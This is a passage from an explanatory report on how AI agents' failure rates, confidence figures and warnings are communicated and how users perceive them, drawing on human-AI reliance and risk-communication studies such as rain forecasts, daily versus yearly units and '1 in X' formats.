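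Qwen's results varied much more. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but every time on only 11%, so on 78% of tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Trying again after a failure could therefore work, but a user might not notice the failure, because many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made changes that were valid in themselves. The testers also restored the company's records before every run, which a real business usually can't do, so a second attempt at a refund might pay the customer twice.

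A second attempt may also fail, as with some of METR's tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a group of analytical tasks on which failures recurred across three attempts, and 11 of the 13 agents did not get any of those tasks right on all three attempts.

The right number of runs depends on the user. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers has good reason to care about success on all 20 runs, while a customer who wants one refund cares about success on one. As with the length of time in a lifetime figure, anyone who wants an agent to look worse can choose a larger k. The measure is also an average over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how consistency changes on individual tasks, so an agent could improve on some and get worse on others without the figure changing.

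### A confidence figure for each answer

A profile describes a whole system, but users have to judge one answer at a time. A confidence figure on each answer could help them decide when to rely on the system, which an overall rate can't do. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, a user who couldn't tell routine questions from unusual ones could still get 86 right if the assistant showed high confidence on the routine ones and low confidence on the others. If it showed the same figure on every question, that figure could be correct on average, but the user would get at most 62 right.

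Researchers therefore separate calibration from discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is usually higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination matters more for deciding what to check. Suppose the office agent flags the 5% of tasks with the lowest confidence, and these include 80% of its failures. Checking them would take about 2 hours a year and save about 3.5 of the 4.4 hours otherwise lost. If its confidence were unrelated to its failures, the same 2 hours of checking would save about 13 minutes.

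Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, and found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on customer service tasks, but not on the more open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks, agents' confidence may be about right on average but still be a poor guide to which tasks need checking.

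Even when the figures are informative, people may not use them well. The most encouraging results come from *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
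| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with either kind of figure than with no AI, but they made only about one more correct judgment in 40 than with the prediction alone. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight mistakes came with suitably low figures and the other four with misleadingly high ones. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the mistakes with low figures, but more likely to follow the mistakes with high figures.

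In another experiment, confidence figures made no detectable difference. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an imperfect automated aid. About half of them saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Those who did followed its advice on turning 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their steering was no safer, and they trusted the aid about as much. They followed 61% of its wrong advice, compared with 51% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance too.

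However, the confidence figures in this experiment were not very informative. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's advice on turning was right about 59% of the time on hard problems and every time on easy ones. The students could have learned more about the aid's reliability from how hard each problem looked. Across both groups, they followed the aid on 81% of easy problems and 64% of hard ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a compressed confidence scale adds little, but weak evidence against confidence figures in general.

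The value of a confidence figure may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people visual pattern puzzles called RAVEN matrices and 80 others logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. In both experiments the AI answered six out of ten questions correctly. Some people saw only its answer, some also saw the probability it gave to each option, and some saw an explanation written by a language model.

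| Information shown | Correct on visual puzzles | Correct on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer and a model-written explanation | no significant difference | 72.5% |

The probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone on either task. On the logic questions, people who saw them scored below the 60% they would have reached by copying the AI every time. Explanations worked much better on those questions, perhaps because readers can check a written argument step by step. On the visual puzzles, people who read explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities. With only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

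The probabilities for the visual puzzles contained useful information. The researchers tried a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its probabilities clearly favoured one option and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the people who saw the probabilities. The team applied it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that software could sometimes use confidence figures better than people do, for instance by sending only doubtful cases to a person.

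Presentation may explain part of the problem. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people to judge whether photographs of moles showed cancer, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. People who saw how often the AI would be right in 100 similar cases were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was high, but people who saw its confidence as a percentage were not. However, the people shown frequencies were not significantly less likely to switch to wrong answers, and each group had only about a dozen people.

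### Warnings in words

Many chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The same warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Some researchers would replace it with a fuller account of where and why a system fails.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this idea for health advice. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line beneath the example chatbot conversations. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. All five groups then looked at the same five conversations, on topics such as arthritis and loneliness, and answered questions about their trust.

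The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of a little under half the typical spread between individuals (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did, while explaining how the models work made no significant difference. But people who read the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.97 for the group that saw only the standard line.

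Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with little knowledge of AI, and raised confidence only among people with more. The test of knowledge had only two questions, and the researchers looked for ten such differences in effect, so the result for trust in particular could be due to chance, though the result for confidence was stronger.

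The effects also varied by task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a disability. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot whatever they had read.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as correcting misplaced trust, but they did not measure how much trust the chatbots deserved. They also measured only what people said, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught more errors. Greater confidence isn't necessarily a good sign either, since some people may already have been too sure of themselves. Every group saw either the cards or the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", so the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect.

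In their comments on the cards, many people said they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. This suggests that a general warning could lower users' scores. For example, if it led a user who had always followed the assistant to overrule it on a random 40 of the 100 disagreements, the user's score would fall from 62 to about 52.

Zhou and colleagues prefer words to numbers partly because they think nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm. This is plausible, since harm depends on what the person does next. The argument is less convincing for errors, because OpenAI already measures error rates on medical, legal and financial prompts. A warning about one of those subjects could include the measured rate.

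More specific advice about failures can improve people's judgment. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people a lesson on what an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was good and bad at. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). But no comparison group skipped the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were also doctoral students in language processing and their friends, who probably understood the lesson better than most users would.

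The lesson made people worse at predicting the model's failures on some topics. For questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. Knowing that the model will probably fail also doesn't help someone who can't answer the question themselves. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that they answered no more questions correctly with the model's help. Advice about where an AI fails therefore works best when users have another source to consult, such as a doctor or a reliable website.

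Such advice may become harder to give as models improve. Stringham and colleagues counted a type of question as worth teaching users about if a model got at least a third of those questions wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so a user who checked only that type would have missed the other 89%. A developer could also warn about types with lower error rates, but users would then have more types to remember, and most of the answers they checked would be correct.

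## Does the unit alone change how large a risk seems?

If people converted perfectly between units, the office agent would seem equally reliable whether its maker quoted 1 failure in 500 tasks or 25 failures in ten years. Psychologists have tested this for decades by describing the same risk to people in different forms. Nearly all of these experiments are about weather, disease or floods, so they bear on AI only by analogy. Most also measure how large a risk seems to people, not how accurately they judge it.

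### A percentage of what?

When a percentage has no stated reference class, readers have to supply their own. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of 750 people in five cities about what a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The options were rain "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", rain for 30% of the time, and rain in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

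| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | 30% of days (about two-thirds) |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | 30% of the time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | 30% of the time |
| Milan | 203 | online only | 30% of the time |
| Athens | 108 | none | 30% of the time, by a small margin |

Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities chose the correct reading, and in all four cities it was the option people most often called least appropriate. Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. The correlation between choosing the correct reading and the share of a person's life spent with rain probabilities in the media was 0.2.

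The share of people who misread a forecast also depends on the answer options they are given. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, a similar question. Only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading, but 56% mistook the chance of rain at any one point for the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. In the five-city survey, the correct option also sounded the strangest, because there is only one tomorrow, so some people may have disliked the wording rather than the idea. Susan Joslyn's team at the University of Washington later questioned 450 students about rain forecasts. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that Joslyn estimated only about half of people know the correct meaning.

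Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to the forecast to say that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that rain follows 3 out of 10 such predictions. Joslyn's team found that people made fewer mistakes when the forecast also showed the chance of no rain. Showing that chance rules out reading the percentage as a share of the time or area, because both readings imply that it will certainly rain.

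Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. Gigerenzer's team asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for people with the correct reading, 54% for those with the time reading and 51% for those with the area reading. The largest gap is a quarter of the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.25).

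A wrong reference class can matter more in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, and many thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. They worried less once the psychiatrist said that three to five of every 10 patients report a problem. Gigerenzer and Galesic, in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, tested the original statement on 190 people in Berlin. Among those aged 18 to 35, 73% understood it as a share of patients, compared with 34% of those aged 60 to 77. A third of the older group thought it meant a share of sexual encounters. Skill with numbers made much less difference than age.

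Gigerenzer and Galesic also quote an official statement that condoms are "85-98% effective at preventing pregnancy". The usual measure of effectiveness is the share of women who become pregnant in their first year of using a method. Somebody who took 85% to mean a 15% risk each time a couple has sex would expect an 80% chance of pregnancy after ten times.

"95% reliable" invites the same confusion. Suppose that an assistant gives 20 answers, each containing 10 claims.

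| Possible meaning of "95% reliable" | What a user should expect from 20 answers |
|---|---|
| 95% of answers contain no mistakes | 1 answer with a mistake |
| 95% of claims are correct | 10 wrong claims, in about 8 of the answers if mistakes are independent |
| The service is available 95% of the time | 1 request with no answer, and no information about the other 19 |
| 95% of users never see a mistake | No mistakes for most people, and possibly many for a few |

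The number of answers with a mistake ranges from one to eight, so these misreadings could affect reliance much more than the rain misreadings affected umbrella use. The drug example also suggests that people choose a reference class from their own point of view. A developer may be thinking of test questions, while a user thinks of today's questions. "About 5 in every 100 answers to medical questions contain a mistake" takes longer to read, but it fits only the first row of the table.

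### Every day or every year

Experiments on time periods seem to contradict each other. In three studies from *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) gave students articles about health hazards. Some students read that "a significant number" of people were affected every day, and others read the same sentence with "every year". The students then estimated their own risk on a scale from 0 to 100.

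| Hazard | Students in the study | "Every day" | "Every year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 46 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Mobile phone radiation | 64 | 67.9 | 25.6 |
| Heart disease | 153 | 55.5 | 41.6 |

The difference for phone radiation is about 1.7 times the typical spread between individuals, which is very large for a change of one word. The row for the heart disease study compares only two of its eight groups, with about 19 students each.

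Chandran and Menon think that a day feels closer than a year, which makes the hazard seem more concrete. Consistent with this, Lermer, Streicher and colleagues found that people rate risks as more likely when they are thinking concretely (*Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks*, 2016). The effect of the unit reversed when the article students read was about people avoiding heart disease. Those told that a significant number avoided it "every day" put their own risk at 33.6, compared with 41.6 for those told "every year".

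In the "every year" version, students were more interested in learning about phone radiation when the suggested precautions were easy, such as using a hands-free device, than when they were hard, such as keeping calls short. The difficulty made no difference in the "every day" version. This could matter for AI because checking an answer takes effort, but the students only said whether they wanted to learn more and receive a newsletter.

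However, these studies did not hold the risk constant. If a "significant number" is the same number in both sentences, the daily version describes 365 times as many cases, so students who rated it as riskier may have been reading carefully. Chandran and Menon asked students what the phrase meant and found that they inferred a larger share of people were at risk in the daily version.

Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, restored the numbers. They gave 48 Australian students the death tolls for 11 causes, such as 100 people a day or 36,500 a year for cancer. Every student rated both versions, a week apart, on a scale from 0 to 25. This time the yearly version seemed riskier, averaging 14.53 against 13.23, a difference of about a third of the typical spread between individuals. The average yearly rating was higher for all 11 causes. Overall, 30 of the 48 students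 rated the yearly version higher, and the other 18 rated the daily version higher.

Reporting deaths per year instead of per day multiplied the printed number by 365 but raised the average rating by only 1.3 points. By comparison, students who saw the daily figures rated cancer 9.5 points higher than AIDS, which killed about a hundredth as many people. Some of that gap may reflect what they already knew about the two diseases. Still, students clearly didn't treat 36,500 deaths a year as hundreds of times worse than 100 a day, and most of them largely adjusted for the change in unit.

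*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found a similar result for flood risk. In two studies, people perceived more danger when they saw the risk for a long period, such as 30 years, than when they saw it for one year. But a 1% yearly chance of a flood does become a 26% chance over 30 years. People who rate the 26% figure as more dangerous may be correctly judging the risk over 30 years, or they may be ignoring the period, and their ratings don't show which.

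Differences in what participants were shown can reconcile these results. Chandran and Menon gave no numbers, so the period was the only clue to how common the hazard was, and a shorter period implied more cases. Bonner and Newell gave numbers, and the larger one slightly swayed most students. In the flood studies, the longer period also came with a larger number. However, this doesn't explain two unpublished studies that Chandran and Menon mention, in which the daily version still seemed riskier with equivalent numbers. Bonner and Newell suggest that people who are less comfortable with numbers may pay more attention to the period.

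For AI, this suggests that a vague warning such as "users report mistakes every day" would be more alarming than the same warning with "every year". If the warning gave figures, the yearly version would probably be the more alarming one, with 2.5 failures a year seeming slightly worse than 1 failure in 100 working days. The evidence for the second prediction is one published experiment in which 48 students rated causes of death for the average Australian, not the reliability of something they used.

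### Larger numbers and "1 in X"

People judging a risk look at the number of cases and don't allow enough for how many people or events they are out of. Psychologists call this ratio bias. In a study by Yamagishi (1997), described by Bonner and Newell, people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. In a study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006), people accepted a medical treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when they saw deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they saw deaths per 1,000. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (Pedersen, 2017) extends the effect to people's attitudes on policy.

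Leaving out the number of chances can make this worse. People normally judge a threat as less likely to reach them when it is spread over a larger group. When they see only how many people will be affected, not how many are exposed, they judge it as more likely to reach them when the group is larger. The figure of 26 million wrong AI Overviews an hour is such a count unless the number of searches appears beside it.

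Larger numbers also make differences between products seem bigger. Burson, Larrick and Lynch, in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, found that people distinguish more sharply between options when the scale has larger numbers, as with a price per year instead of per month. Suppose a rival to the office agent fails 1 task in 400. Per 100 tasks, the office agent fails 0.2 times and the rival 0.25 times, so they seem about equally reliable. Over ten years of one person's use, the office agent fails 25 times and the rival 31 times, which seems like a good reason to switch from the rival. Which impression is right depends on what the rival costs and how much harm each failure does.

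The common "1 in X" format is an exception to ratio bias, which implies that 10 in 120 should seem larger than 1 in 12. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people thought a health risk was more likely, and worried more, when it was given as 1 in 12. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) ran five replications in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, and three found no significant effect. They found a real but moderate effect (g = 0.42) when they pooled these with the original results. This means a random person shown "1 in X" would give a higher rating than a random person shown the other format about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

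Even the 0.42 estimate may be too high. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) discuss a comparison of 15 psychological effects in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. Pooled published studies gave estimates about three times as large as coordinated replications in many laboratories. If the same were true here, 0.42 would fall to 0.14, and the 62% would fall to 54%. The pooled figure for "1 in X" is probably less inflated than most, because it includes five replications whose disappointing results were published. The effect may also extend to decisions, as Sirota and Juanchich argue in *Ratio format shapes health decisions* that it has practical significance for what people choose.

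Nobody has fully explained why "1 in X" has the opposite effect to ratio bias. One plausible reason is that "1 in 12" makes people picture a single person, who could be them, while "10 in 120" makes them picture a crowd.

The office agent's rates of 1 in 10,000 decisions, 1 in 500 tasks and 1 in 50 hours all use this format. It also makes comparing products awkward, because a larger denominator means a smaller risk. A fixed denominator avoids both problems. The office agent fails 20 tasks in every 10,000 and its rival fails 25, so a reader can see at once which is worse and by how much.

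Giving the average time between failures can also lead people to judge risk as if failures kept to a schedule. Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2018), in *Expressing flood likelihood*, gave people either a probability of flooding or a return period, as in "a 100-year flood", and varied whether a flood had happened recently. People given a return period tended to think a flood was less likely just after one had occurred and more likely when there hadn't been one for a while.

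A user who hears that an agent fails "once every 50 hours" could assume that failures are evenly spaced and stop checking its work for a while after one occurs. If failures come in bursts, another is more likely during that time. "A 2% chance of failure in any hour" gives the same rate without suggesting a schedule.

### Frequencies against percentages

Gigerenzer and Galesic recommend frequencies, such as "5 in 100 answers", over percentages, such as "a 5% chance". Their strongest argument is that a frequency has to include its reference class. But "5% of answers" also includes it, so the benefit may come from including the class rather than from using a frequency. The Berlin survey can't settle this, because everybody saw the percentage. Gigerenzer and Galesic also acknowledge that some patients misinterpret a risk even when the class is clear.

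Stating a risk as a frequency instead of a percentage can change decisions even when the reference class is clear in both. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A frequency seems to make people imagine the 20 violent patients. Bonner and Newell cite similar work in which frequencies made a vaccine's side effects easier to imagine.

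In this case the frequency made people more cautious, whereas hearing a frequency made the psychiatrist's patients less anxious. The direction of the effect seems to depend on what people imagined beforehand. The patients had pictured their own encounters going wrong, and the frequency made them think of other patients instead. The clinicians probably had nothing particular in mind until the frequency gave them something frightening to picture.

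An AI developer therefore can't assume that frequencies will make users either more or less wary. "2 in every 1,000 tasks fail" might barely change how risky the AI seems if the failures are misfiled receipts, which don't frighten people, but might change it a lot if they are deleted folders. In the small experiment with photographs of moles, frequencies encouraged people to accept an AI's confident suggestions, so they can increase reliance as well as caution.

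### Adding up small risks

People are poor at working out how a small risk accumulates. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
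| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on winning seven draws in a row to the bet on a single draw, and the single draw to the bet on winning at least once in seven tries. This ranking reversed the bets' actual chances of winning. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the stated probability of one draw, such as 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws. They predicted that people would underestimate how often complex systems fail, because such systems have many parts and each part rarely fails.

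The same mistake would make people overconfident about agents. Someone who starts from 99% accuracy per step and adjusts too little will underestimate how often a long task goes wrong. But the bets differed by only a few percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

Bonner and Newell explain their own result the same way, saying that people start from the number of deaths and adjust too little for the period. If this explanation is right, no single figure suits every purpose. Users who see the office agent's failure rate of 0.2% per task will underestimate its 92% chance of failing at least once in a year, while users who see the 92% will overestimate the risk of the next task.

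The simplest remedy is to calculate the cumulative risk for people. In six experiments with large sums at stake, people were more willing to protect themselves when they saw the chance of a loss over a longer period, and the effect was no smaller when they learned from the results of their own decisions. These experiments provide stronger evidence than the seat-belt studies, which mostly measured attitudes and intentions. The finding about learning from results is also encouraging for AI, since most users learn about an assistant by using it many times.

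Teaching people to do the calculation themselves may persuade them less. Bradt's *Comparing the effects of behaviorally informed interventions on flood insurance demand* tested a short statistics lesson against two "nudges", one informational and one emotional, among 331 people. Both nudges raised the amount people would pay for flood insurance by more than the lesson did.

But paying more for insurance isn't always an improvement. If a house has a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cost $100,000, insurance against it is worth about $1,000 a year, or somewhat more to an owner who dislikes risk. Seeing the risk over 30 years helps an owner if it raises what they would pay each year from $400 to $900. If it raises another owner's limit from $1,000 to $2,500, it has probably made that owner's judgment worse.

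### Perceived risk and accuracy

Most of these experiments can't show which format is better, because a rating of risk has no correct value. Nobody can say whether cancer should be rated 18.9 or 19.4 on a scale from 0 to 25. If the same person rates the same risk differently in two formats, the format has had an effect, but either rating could be the more sensible one.

Perceived risk can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. In a third study, Keller and colleagues found that people shown photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived more risk than a comparison group, though the photographs contained no information about how likely a flood was. The problem is even clearer in the phone radiation study, where "every day" raised the students' average estimate of their own risk to 68 out of 100, far above anything the evidence on phone radiation supports. With "every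 year", the average was 26, which was also too high but much closer.

The studies whose questions did have correct answers measured narrower things. The rain and antidepressant surveys tested whether people knew what a percentage referred to, and the marble bets tested whether they could rank combined probabilities. Some later research compared people's estimates with the true probability and found that the "1 in X" format leads them to overestimate health risks. This overestimation is a better reason to avoid the format than the earlier finding that it makes risks seem larger.

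A format that makes every risk seem larger helps people who underestimate failures but further misleads people who overestimate them. Suppose one user thinks the office agent fails 1 task in 2,000 and another thinks it fails 1 in 100, when the true rate is 1 in 500. If a new format raises both estimates by half, the first user will be too low by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4, and the second will be too high by a factor of 7.5 instead of 5. Stating the true rate clearly could correct both estimates.

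Users also need to tell large risks from small ones, and a format that raises every rating may not help with that. In Bonner and Newell's experiment, the yearly figures raised the rating for AIDS more than the rating for cancer, so the gap between them shrank from 9.5 points to 7.8. The narrowing could be due to chance, since the effect of the format didn't differ significantly between causes of death. But the results show no sign that the more alarming format made the students better at telling a common cause of death from a rare one.

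## Does a stated failure rate change what users rely on?

The unit of a failure rate matters only if the figure affects what users do, and not just how risky the system seems. In experiments on AI advice, people do respond to a system's stated accuracy (the overall success rate they are told), but usually less than they should, and less still once they have seen how the system performs.

### Stated accuracy against experience

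Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions from the model. After 20 dates, they learned how many they had predicted correctly and that the model had got 80% right.

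*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results from before that point. People who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, and switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

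A difference of five percentage points in agreement can reflect a larger difference in reliance, because people would have given many of the same answers without the model. The 75% agreement rate and 30% switching rate imply that people's first predictions already matched the model's about 64% of the time. If the same was true of those who saw 90% or 95%, they must have switched in about 44% of disagreements instead of 30%.

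Following the model in 44% of disagreements was probably still too little. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone and can't tell which of the model's predictions are wrong. If the model is 80% accurate, following it in 30% of disagreements would raise their accuracy to 66%, following it in 44% would raise it to 69%, and always following it would raise it to 80%. The high stated accuracy helped in this case because people were relying on the model too little, but it would have done harm if the model had been less accurate than they were.

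Stated accuracy had less effect once people had seen the model's score. It explained 3.6% of the variation between people in how often they agreed with the model in the first half, before they saw the score, and 0.7% in the second half. He and colleagues describe the effect as cancelled out, which is too strong, because the remaining difference was larger than chance would easily produce.

The effect of a stated accuracy depends on how well people then see the model perform. In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. When the model got all of the first 20 dates right, people who had read the higher figure followed the model more often afterwards. When it got only 55% right, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. This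 time the stated figure still made a difference after people had seen the model get 55% right.

The model with a perfect record most resembles a reliable AI product. After 20 tasks, 96% of the office agent's users would have seen no failures, but so would 67% of the users of an agent that failed ten times as often. Users would need weeks of experience to tell these two agents apart, so a stated rate could influence them for much longer than it influenced people who saw the model's score after 20 dates. However, Yin and colleagues tested only stated accuracies between 50% and 95%, and people who respond to the difference between 60% and 90% may not respond to the difference between 98% and 99.8%.

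Users also lack a screen that shows exactly how often their assistant has been right, so they have to rely on an impression, which can drift. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. People who reviewed a system for finding objects in photographs thought it was getting worse, while people who reviewed systems for sorting texts by topic thought those systems were getting better. With the photographs, people who corrected the system's mistakes by hand also thought it was less accurate than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Users who spend a lot of time fixing an agent's work may likewise overestimate how often it fails, and a stated rate could help correct that.

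People also respond weakly to failures they have watched. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

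| Failures seen in ten diagrams | Value of a try if the tool keeps failing at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Four extra failures cut the value of a try by 20 cents but lowered the average bid by only 6 cents. People may have bid low partly because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they could do it well. That would explain the low bids, but it less easily explains why bids fell so little as failures increased.

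Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. People bid an average of $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people seemed to react more to how many failures they saw than to which diagrams the tool failed on. This is worrying because today's AI systems often fail at things people find easy, and users need to know where a system fails to check the right tasks. However, we can't tell from the average bids whether people noticed which diagrams the tool got wrong.

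### Users who overrate themselves

He and colleagues wondered whether people under-rely on accurate systems because they don't fully understand what a percentage means. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third read the same figure with a comparison saying that the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine was against covid, or about as reliable as French trains are at running on time.

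| Information shown | People | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87 | 54% |
| Advice and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Advice, "75%" and a comparison | 102 | 48% |

The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. Neither the percentage nor the comparisons made a detectable difference to how often people followed the advice, and people who saw the comparisons made slightly worse decisions. Self-rated skill with numbers made no clear difference either. The comparisons also brought in people's opinions of the things being compared. One person distrusted the system because they distrusted the weather forecast, and several knew nothing about French trains. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw comparisons from different subjects, and the comparisons again weren't enough to produce appropriate reliance.

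Stated accuracy may still have an effect. Yin and colleagues had also found no effect for figures of 60% and 70%, and 75% is only slightly higher. The study by He and colleagues had enough participants to detect a moderate effect, but the effect in the speed-dating experiment was smaller than that.

According to He and colleagues, this happened because people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people judged the same ten loans without advice and got only 43% right. Somebody who believes they are right 80% of the time has good reason to overrule a system that is right 75% of the time, however well they understand the figure. The study didn't measure this overconfidence directly, but the explanation fits the speed-dating results from Yin and colleagues. After people saw their own score and the model's, they tended to trust the model more if it had beaten them, unless it had fallen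 far short of its stated accuracy.

A failure rate, whatever its unit, is therefore not enough for users, who also need to know how often they would be right without the system. A developer could partly address this by publishing how often people get the same tasks right without help, as in "the system judges 7 loans in 10 correctly, and people working alone judge about 4 in 10 correctly". An individual user may be much better or worse than that average, but the loan experiment suggests that the average would surprise many users.

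### "Correct 80%" or "incorrect 20%"

People can also understand a percentage and still give it the wrong weight. Prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, holds that people act as if they had replaced each probability p with a decision weight, w(p). In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

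where γ was about 0.61 for gambles that people could win. An 80% chance then gets a weight of 0.61, and a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26. People treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher.

If users weighted an AI system's accuracy in the same way, they would treat "correct 80% of the time" as if the system were right 61% of the time, and "incorrect 20% of the time" as if it were wrong 26% of the time, or right 74% of the time. The same system would therefore seem considerably more accurate when its maker reported its error rate instead of its accuracy.

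Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) tested weighting of this kind for AI accuracy in two experiments, with 91 and 20 people. People gave too little weight to high accuracies and too much to low ones, and "correct 80%" affected them differently from "incorrect 20%". With so few people, the size of these effects is uncertain. The formula also can't predict the direction of the wording effect for other products, because "incorrect" might draw attention to failures that users would otherwise have overlooked.

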